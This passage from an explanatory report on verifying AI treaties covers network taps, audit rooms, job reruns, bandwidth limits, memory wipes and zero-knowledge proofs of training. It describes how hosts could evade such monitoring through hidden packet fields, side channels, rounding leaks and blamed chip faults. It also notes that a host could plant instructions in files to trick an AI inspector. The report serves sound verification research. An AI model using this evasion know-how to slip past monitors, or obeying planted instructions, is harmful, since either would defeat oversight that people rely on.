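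*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the tap for the point where a data centre connects to the outside world. This version also has to stop the host from hiding messages in outgoing traffic. Some fields in each data packet's header can hold almost any number, so a host could use them to send results from a banned job. The device overwrites these fields with random numbers.

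If one side chose the numbers alone, it could hide a message in them. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. It writes a 1 wherever the digits differ and a 0 wherever they match, so 0110 from the host and 1010 from the inspectors give 1100. As long as one side picks its digits at random, the result is random too.

The audit room uses at least three sets of computers from different suppliers, including one that the host trusts, one that the inspectors trust and one that a third party trusts. All the sets receive the same data, and no result leaves the room unless their results match. A rigged set therefore can't release a secret or approve a banned job alone. It can still block an embarrassing result by producing a different one, so any mismatch leads to an investigation. A deliberate fault can also send a signal, because someone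 outside can see that no result came out. The two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

Rerunning a large model still requires powerful chips that neither side can fully check. Cankaya would pair each chip with a much simpler computer, which would send it the inputs for a job but not the host's claimed answer. The simple computer would then compare the chip's answer with the claimed one. A rigged chip could return a wrong answer, but it would have no claimed answer to copy.

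This is a promising way around the authentication problem, but it shifts some of the difficulty to designing the computers and guarding the equipment. If all three computers had the same flaw, an attacker might be able to exploit it in all of them at once, so they shouldn't share much hardware or software. Guards, cameras and sensors would have to watch the taps and the audit room continuously. Cankaya and colleagues say that their tap still needs testing in hardware. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

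### How many jobs must inspectors rerun?

Suppose the inspectors rerun 1 percent of all jobs, chosen at random, and the host has run 300 that break the rules. Each has a 99 percent chance of escaping selection, so the chance that the inspectors pick at least one is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If the host ran only ten banned jobs, the chance would be about 10 percent. As with the random choice of racks, a large training run is easier to catch than a small experiment. If each step of training counts as a job and the run has 10,000 steps, rerunning even 0.1 percent of jobs would almost certainly include at least one of those steps.

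The calculation assumes that every rerun is conclusive. If the inspectors recognised only half the banned jobs they reran, their chance of catching the host in 300 reruns would fall to about 78 percent. The calculation also assumes that the host cannot leave jobs out of the records, which is why the tap has to cover every cable.

The inspectors could instead check a fixed number of jobs. If 1 percent of all jobs break the rules, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation, however many jobs there are in total. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would detect a violation rate of 0.1 percent with 96 percent confidence. This makes it practical to check a huge data centre, but a low violation rate there can still mean many violations. In an example in Cankaya's working paper, 200,000 chips handle about 17 billion requests a day, of which 0.1 percent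 would be 17 million. The treaty would have to set the sample size according to how much cheating would matter.

Cankaya argues that the inspectors don't need to catch everything, because a government that has signed a treaty would want to keep any cheating secret, and a single detection would expose it. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the loss that would follow, is greater than the expected gain. But a government could build a copy of the system and practise on it until it found a reliable attack. It might also decide that a decisive lead in AI was worth almost any penalty.

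### When the rerun gives a different answer

A job can produce a slightly different answer the second time it runs, even if nobody has cheated. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer rounds to one decimal place after every step. If it starts with 1.0 and adds 0.04 twice, the total stays at 1.0. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.1, and the total is 1.1. Running a model involves a huge number of additions, and the chips may group them differently depending on how many requests they are handling at once. A tiny difference can occasionally change a word in the answer, and every later word depends on the ones before it.

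An audit room could accept small differences between the original results and its rerun, but then a host could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues consider this the largest remaining leak through their tap. Alternatively, the audit room could reproduce the original calculation exactly. To make this possible, the host would record the type of chip, the software versions, the precise weights, how it divided the work between chips and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya has shown with a small model, Qwen3 4B, that software can use such details to imitate the original chip's rounding. Cankaya had not optimised this proof of concept for speed, so it doesn't show how quickly an audit room could rerun jobs from a frontier model.

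Even exact reruns would cause some false alarms. If inspectors reran 10,000 jobs a day and an innocent fault spoiled one in 10,000, they would get about one false alarm a day. They couldn't tell from a failed rerun alone whether the cause was cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed a digit in memory. Inspectors who treated every mismatch as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, but if they routinely excused mismatches, a cheat could blame the equipment. Cankaya recommends extensive testing to learn what ordinary faults look like, and a procedure agreed in advance under which the host discloses more at each stage until the cause is clear. Britain and Norway needed a similar agreement about what a red light would mean.

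### Signals that bypass the cable

The taps can't record a signal that doesn't travel through the cable. Electronic equipment gives off radio waves and sound and changes the current in its power lines, and an attacker can use any of these as a hidden route, known as a side channel, to send information. Filters and shielded enclosures can weaken the signals, and jammers can drown them out.

Cankaya thinks that blocking every possible signal from a whole data centre is impractical, but that inspectors could make side channels too slow for most purposes. This might be enough, because the useful results of a large AI job, such as a set of weights, are usually far too big to send over a slow link. But a host might be able to use the results inside the building without sending them out, so inspectors would also have to account for how the chips spent their time.

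The audit room needs much stricter protection because it contains both the host's secrets and computers that the inspectors control. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few digits could matter there. But the room might hold as few as three racks, which are easier to shield and guard than a whole data centre.

### What should the finding be?

Checking that a model is on a permitted list is straightforward, because the computers only have to compare its weights with the approved version. Other rules require judgement. If an agreement forbade using AI for fraud or secret influence campaigns, the audit room would need software that could interpret a conversation.

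Cankaya suggests using AI models as inspectors. In an existing system called Agentic Witnessing, a language model reads private files and can return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". This resembles the red and green lights of a nuclear information barrier, and the AI code reviewer that Scher proposed for research bans. Agentic Witnessing depends on commercial enclaves, but Cankaya thinks its software could move to the new audit room. A host could also write instructions into its files to trick the AI inspector, so the reliability of a "true" answer would depend on how well the model resists such tricks.

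### Limiting the connections between chips

A much simpler method would limit how quickly groups of chips can exchange data. During training, many groups of chips work on copies of a large model and must constantly share their adjustments to its weights. Once the model is finished and serving customers, each group can answer requests with little need to communicate with the others. A low speed limit on the cables between groups should therefore make large training runs impractically slow while still allowing companies to serve finished models.

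Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026), supervised by MIRI's Aaron Scher. They measured the traffic between two servers, each with two A100s, an older type of Nvidia AI chip.

| Job | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Training two language models | 2–3 gigabytes a second on average |
| Training with infrequent exchanges | Bursts of 150–200 megabytes a second |
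| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second |
| Answering in text | About 10 kilobytes a second |

The proposed limit was 1 megabyte a second. All the ordinary uses stayed below it once the model had loaded, but loading the model exceeded it, so a treaty would need either an exception for loading or a separate route that inspectors could check. Image generation used 70 percent of the limit, which suggests that a busier service might need a higher one.

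The training with infrequent exchanges used DiLoCo, in which each server works alone for hundreds of steps before sharing its results. DiLoCo cut the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts still triggered the alarm. At 1 megabyte a second, the ordinary run would need about 116 days to exchange its data, while the DiLoCo run would need about 28 hours. Further improvements in such methods could make the limit much less effective.

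Four chips are also a poor model of a frontier data centre. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test methods that adjust only a small part of a model, or reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of ordinary model use and relatively little conventional training, so it may need much less communication. Limiting the cables between groups also does not stop training within one group.

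The prototype measured traffic with software on the host's own servers, and its designers call it "trivially spoofable". A real inspection would need separate hardware that the host couldn't secretly alter. Amodo Design, a British engineering company, built a prototype in 2026 that limits traffic with a programmable network card. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* claims that limits of this kind would make it at least 350 times less efficient to secretly train a model ten times the size of today's largest. Lucid develops verification products, so this estimate needs an independent check.

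Connection limits, like the neutron counts under the INF Treaty, are a crude test that reveals little. Inspectors learn how much data crosses a cable without seeing any of it, and this may be enough to enforce a halt to large training runs. They can't tell from it which model a company is serving or what customers use it for. To find that out, they need taps and reruns, or something equally intrusive.

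Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps where a data centre connects to the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the price of the data centre. Taps on the much faster connections inside would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 percent, and would probably have to record random samples because there is too much traffic to capture in full. If the host only serves models, inspectors can often avoid tapping the internal connections by putting taps around each group of a few hundred chips. A large training run spreads across many groups, so inspectors would have to tap the internal connections or treat the whole cluster as one group.

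### Putting the monitor on the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a three-part series known as FlexHEG, proposes attaching the monitor to the AI chip. A second processor, the guarantee processor, would check that the chip's work followed agreed rules. Both would sit inside a secure enclosure designed to prevent the owner from tampering with them. In one version, the guarantee processor would act as the network card, so data would have to pass through it to reach other chips. The guarantee processors could then add up the calculations done by a group of chips and enforce a compute threshold.

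Unlike a tap, a monitor built into the chip would go wherever the chip went, including to an undeclared site, and could stop a banned job instead of discovering it weeks later. The governments could also update the rules without replacing the hardware.

However, both sides would have to trust the guarantee processor, its enclosure and the factory that made them, and Cankaya's design tries to avoid requiring such trust. Cankaya also doubts that any unguarded enclosure could resist a major state in the near future. And new chips take years to design and manufacture, while Cankaya wants a system that countries could install within weeks or months of reaching an agreement. FlexHEG may suit later chips better than those already in use.

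### Proving that a memory is empty

A host might use spare capacity for a secret job and store the results until it found a way to send them out. Inspectors could make this harder by periodically having the host overwrite its chips' memory with data that the inspectors have chosen, and prove that it is storing all of that data. If the memory can hold 100 gigabytes and the host proves that it is storing 100 gigabytes of the inspectors' data, there is no room for anything else.

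*Memory Wipes* (samdorey), a technical note for Amodo, describes a method in which inspectors send a short starting value, and the host's computer uses it to calculate a long series of numbers that fills the memory. The inspectors then ask for the numbers at random locations and allow about a thousandth of a second for each answer, which is long enough to look up a number but too short to recalculate it. In tests, a processor could perform about 41,000 hashes in that time, so the engineers designed the calculation to require at least 65,536 hashes to recreate a missing number.

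The engineers first ran the program on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, where it overwrote more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached drive. They then measured how fast a server with Nvidia H200 chips could do the same. From these results, they estimated that wiping the working memory of one tray of a newer Nvidia system, the GB200, would take 43 minutes.

Disks are much slower to wipe. In one test, filling a single one-terabyte drive took about 95 minutes. The often-repeated figure of 24 hours for a full wipe is a projection from that test to a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk storage. Writing to several drives at once might shorten the wipe, as might keeping the disks outside the monitored group of chips.

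Amodo expects a minimal operating system to leave less than one gigabyte unwiped, but has not yet shown this on a full-sized system. The wipe must also cover all the connected machines at once, or the host could move its data from one to another. Network switches have memory too, and the engineers had not worked out how to wipe it.

### How ready was it in 2026?

By 2026, engineers had built working versions of several parts, but nobody had reported assembling them and testing the whole system against determined attackers.

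| Part | What existed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Early prototypes | Proof that the host can't bypass or alter them |
| Rerunning jobs | Exact reruns of a small model | A secure audit room; speed with frontier models |
| Connection limits | Tests on four chips; a hardware prototype | Tests in real data centres and with reinforcement learning |
| Memory wiping | A trial on a small computer; speed tests on a server | A full rack wiped at once, including disks |

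A status report by Amodo found significant progress on the algorithms but much less on turning them into a deployable system, according to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. The report graded four areas as not on track: the security of the computers that rerun jobs, the reporting of results, assurance that taps are correctly installed, and physical security. Attempts to defeat the reruns had not started. Lucid wants to build a place to test such systems, so it has an interest in pointing out the gaps, but the design papers acknowledge many of them too.

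*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers whether checks on model use could substantially slow training. Its author would be confident that they could only if inspectors could do at least one of three things: account for more than 95 percent of the chips' computation, wipe the memory every few minutes, or rerun jobs accurately enough to leave less than 0.01 percent of the output's capacity for hidden messages. The author knew of no prototype that had done any of these. Amodo estimates that a wipe without disks would take 43 minutes, which is far too slow for the second.

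These conditions are meant for a host that is trying to train a model in secret. Companies that only wanted to reassure each other could start with just simple traffic monitors. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think a few weeks of engineering would be enough to install these, and a company could use them voluntarily at first and open them to outside checks later. Two governments that suspected each other of cheating would also need the guarded audit room, which in 2026 was still only a design.

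## Could zero-knowledge proofs verify AI training?

A digital zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it did an agreed calculation correctly without revealing the numbers that went into it. It follows the same logic as the warhead protocols, but it concerns numbers that the company supplies. In the Princeton protocol, neutrons pass through the object itself, so the result depends on what is in the container. A digital proof can show that a certain method turns certain data and starting weights into certain final weights, but not which chips did the work, or when. Inspectors therefore also need evidence that the numbers came from the chips they are monitoring.

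A digital zero-knowledge proof is easier to analyse than a physical one, because its secrecy depends on mathematics rather than on whether an inspector can tell old bubbles in a detector from new ones.

### From a model to a set of equations

A language model mostly multiplies and adds. One small piece of it might multiply two inputs by two weights and add the results, which gives three equations: a = w₁x₁, b = w₂x₂ and y = a + b. If all three hold, the answer y is correct. A proof covers the whole model in this way, using whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours wrap around at 12. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the main steps:

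1. The host converts the model to whole numbers and commits to the weights. To prove training, it also commits to the data.
2. It runs the calculation and keeps every intermediate value.
3. It proves the multiplications with a procedure called sumcheck, explained below.
4. Some functions are awkward to write as equations. For these, the host uses a table of all valid inputs and outputs, and proves that every pair it used is in the table.
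5. The verifier checks the proof against the commitments.

Sumcheck lets the verifier check a long sum without seeing every term. Suppose the host claims that 3, 5, 2 and 7 add up to 17. The first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 9, so the host sends the line through those totals, L(x) = 8 + x. The verifier checks that L(0) + L(1) = 17 and picks a random x, say 10, where the line gives 18. The host must now show that 18 is the sum of just two numbers. The first numbers in each pair, 3 and 2, lie on the line 3 − x, and the second numbers, 5 and 7, lie on 5 + 2x. At x = 10 these lines give −7 and 25, which add up to 18. Another round leaves a single number, which the host proves is consistent with its commitment.

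A host that claimed a total of 20 would have to send a different line, and two different lines cross at most once. With billions of possible values for x, the verifier is very unlikely to pick the crossing point, so the host then has to prove another false sum and will almost certainly fail at the end. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds.

The line in this example reveals the subtotals 8 and 9. Zero-knowledge versions prevent this by masking the host's messages with random numbers.

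The verifier may still learn how the model works. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) defines a proof of training as showing that the developer followed a public algorithm. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also notes that the proofs available in early 2025 did not hide a model's architecture. This is a serious drawback if the algorithm is what the developer most wants to protect.

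### Which treaty claims could a proof support?

A proof could show that a declared run used less than the agreed amount of computing, because the number of operations in each training step follows from the model's design. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) suggests proving other claims too, such as that a run included no reinforcement learning, or that a public classifier flagged only a small share of its data. In ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer proves that a committed dataset produced the committed weights, and auditors can then request the result of a calculation of their choice on either.

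A different approach is to prove how well the finished model performs. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the auditor chooses the type of test, the developer commits to the model's weights, and the auditor then chooses the questions, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The proof shows the model's score but not how the developer trained it. This works better for verifying that a model refuses dangerous requests than for verifying that it lacks a dangerous skill, because a developer could train a model to fail a test of that skill.

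A proof of this kind cannot rule out other training runs. A secret run on undeclared chips produces no commitments, just as an undeclared warhead store would be missing from the cryptographic escrow. Inspectors would still have to count chips and look for hidden sites.

A declared training run can also hide computing. If the starting weights came from an earlier secret run, the proof would count only the later training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave proof of the weights' origin to a future version. Xia and colleagues describe a related trick, in which a developer chooses weights that make a large model equivalent to a much smaller one. A proof that the large model gave the right answers would still be valid, but the host might have produced them with fewer chips and used the rest for something else.

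Cankaya doubts that totals, such as the amount of computing used in a training run, are enough to prevent secret development, and wants evidence that identifies every individual job.

### What the proofs cost

Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one is slow. The figures below, except those in the last two rows, come from Xia and colleagues, who combined published results with their own measurements. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process.

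| What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce it | Compared with the ordinary calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 2,048 tokens (zkLLM) | 13 billion weights | About 13 minutes | About 250 times as long, measured on one layer of a smaller model |
| Writing text (DeepProve) | 270 million weights | 0.7–0.9 seconds per token | 24 to about 1,000 times as long |
| One step of fine-tuning (VeriLoRA) | 13 billion weights | 4–5 minutes | 5,000–11,000 times as long, measured on a smaller model |
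| A test score (zkLLMPoT) | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations | Not reported |
| One step of full training (Kaizen) | VGG-11, an older image-recognition network | About 15 minutes | Not reported |

A company called Attestable claims much better results, with 53 tokens a second from a model with 31 billion weights on a single H100. Its claim comes from a blog post that nobody has independently reviewed.

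The fine-tuning result covers much less than full training. VeriLoRA proves training done with a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs, at 17 to 31 seconds a step, but also restricts training to an add-on. Full training changes every weight, and a frontier run may have 100,000 steps or more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving training would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the training itself. At that ratio, proving a run of 10 million chip-hours would take a million chips about 570 years.

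Proving takes so much computation partly because AI chips are built for numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The intermediate values also take up a lot of memory. Proving a single fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes in total, so the software has to work through one layer at a time. Specialised hardware may help, but of 20 designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only three had been tested on AI models, all of them image networks. They also tried to speed up zkLLM with four software changes, but the proving time fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds because some of the changes slowed it down.

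Methods with weaker guarantees can be much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a model's intermediate values in about 6 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof of the same model. The verifier then checks a few randomly chosen paths through the network. However, the host has to reveal the weights and values along those paths, and the guarantee is weaker than a cryptographic one because it depends on an assumption about how different models behave.

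### Proving a rounded calculation

Rounding, which can make a rerun give a different answer, is also a problem for proofs because their equations are exact. Most systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers and prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. This may not matter to a customer checking that an answer came from the right model, but it matters more to inspectors checking what the chips did, because small differences build up over thousands of training steps.

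Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would instead prove that the chip rounded correctly, using equations that split each number into its sign, exponent and digits. This takes about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition. A single matrix multiplication in Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, would need about 50 trillion equations. Sumcheck can't shorten the work, because it relies on sums coming out the same in any order. The researchers therefore propose checking a random sample of the results.

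### Tying the proof to the cables

Their full design, published in June 2026, combines sampling with network taps:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes the dataset, the starting weights and a detailed specification of one training step. The specification itself stays private.
2. The auditor picks some of the data at random. The developer performs one training step on it and proves that the step followed the specification.
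3. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step. Taps controlled by the auditor hash the traffic between servers.
4. Once these records are final, the auditor chooses steps and values to check. The developer reruns the calculation and proves that the chosen values match the specification, the earlier hashes and, where they crossed a cable, the tap's record.
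5. Each proof also updates a running total of the computing used, which must stay below the declared limit.

The taps connect the proof to real chips. Without them, a developer could invent a consistent record of a run that never happened. They also provide the simplest check on a compute limit. If the developer trains for more steps than it declared, the taps will record more exchanges between servers than the declared run would produce, and the auditor only has to compare the two counts.

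How well sampling works depends on what the developer might be hiding. If 1 percent of the values in a matrix are wrong, checking 4,605 of them will miss every error only about once in 10²⁰ tries. The auditor can't check every training step this closely. If the auditor checks 1,000 of 100,000 steps and 1 percent of the steps break the rules, the chance of missing every violation is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 percent. But if only one step breaks the rules, the auditor has a 1 percent chance of checking it. Those odds are good enough for a compute limit, since one extra step hardly matters, but less so for a ban on particular data.

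Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the system would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run. Most of this comes from making the calculation exactly repeatable, which slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 percent in their tests with eight chips and a model of 7 billion weights. The other costs are mostly projections. Proving one full step of Llama 3.1 would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost $14,000. Their suggested audit would cost only $326,000 because ten of its more than 10,000 checks cover a full step. Checking 1,000 full steps would cost about $14 million, more than the rest of the system would cost.

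### Thirteen open problems

The researchers think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about three years, if others help to solve 13 problems.

| Area | What remains to be solved |
|---|---|
| Proofs | A shortcut for checking rounded matrix multiplication; fewer equations per operation; a proof of the backward pass |
| Repeatable calculation | A fast, exactly repeatable version of one slow part of training; a description of how each type of chip rounds |
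| Monitoring hardware | A tap design open to inspection that handles 400 gigabits a second; matching traffic to calculations; observing traffic inside a server; telling chip faults from cheating |
| Other kinds of training | Models that use only some of their weights for each token; reinforcement learning; runs spread over several data centres |
| Software | A tool that turns ordinary training code into the specification |

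The backward pass, in which the software works out how to adjust each weight, is the riskiest of these. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no proof of it for a complete language model with the chips' own rounding, so the word "possible" in their title is a forecast. They aim to prove it for a model with just a million weights, and say they would need to redesign the protocol if this failed.

A developer that cheated could blame chip faults, as it could with reruns, because a run the size of Llama 3.1's might suffer between 100 and 1,000 silent errors. The design also does not cover models that use only some of their weights for each token, as many frontier models do, or reinforcement learning, which has become a larger part of their training. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, ranks cryptographic proof of training among the mechanisms that treaty verification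 needs most and that are least mature.

### Replaying saved checkpoints

A method called proof of learning takes less computation. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and lets someone else repeat parts of the run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the full record a training transcript. It includes the data, the model's design, the training settings and the saved weights, or checkpoints. The checker loads one checkpoint, repeats the training that followed, and sees whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

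Repeating five of 100 segments, chosen at random, takes about 5 percent of the original computing. Like other random checks, this is likely to catch widespread fraud but miss a single false segment. Unless the calculation is exactly repeatable, the checker must also accept small differences, which a forger could exploit. Xia and colleagues therefore describe the guarantee as statistical instead of cryptographic.

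Someone could also produce a valid transcript for a run other than the one on the monitored chips. To prevent this, the chips could occasionally save or hash a piece of the weights in their memory, and the checker could compare these samples with the transcript. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that this kind of logging would take one to five years to develop. It also mentions testing whether a checkpoint has memorised data that the model had supposedly just seen.

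The main disadvantage of rerunning the training is that whoever does it needs the weights, data and algorithm. The developer has to send them to a data centre that both sides trust, or use something like Cankaya's guarded audit room. A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer do the rerun itself and keep all three secret. Cankaya therefore treats reruns as the main plan and proofs as a replacement if they mature.

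The two methods can share the same records. Xia and colleagues suggest that developers commit to their calculations now and prove selected parts later. This would work only if the developer kept the underlying data. The choice of hash also affects how hard the proofs are to produce. Taps can compute SHA-256 at high speed, but it takes about 100 times as many equations to prove as a hash designed for proofs, according to figures from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

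### Is there a preload for chips?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose no equivalent for chips of the Princeton preload, which brings the count for any genuine warhead to the same total. A host that drew extra electricity to give a permitted job the same power reading every time could also adjust the extra power from moment to moment and produce that reading for any job. The Princeton protocol does not allow such adjustments, because the bubbles in a detector are fixed before the inspector decides where to place it.

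The closest counterpart to the random bubbles is the random numbers that mask the developer's messages in sumcheck. In both cases, the verifier sees only a combination that reveals nothing about the secret. The order of events is also similar, because the developer has to publish its hashes before it learns which steps the auditor will check.
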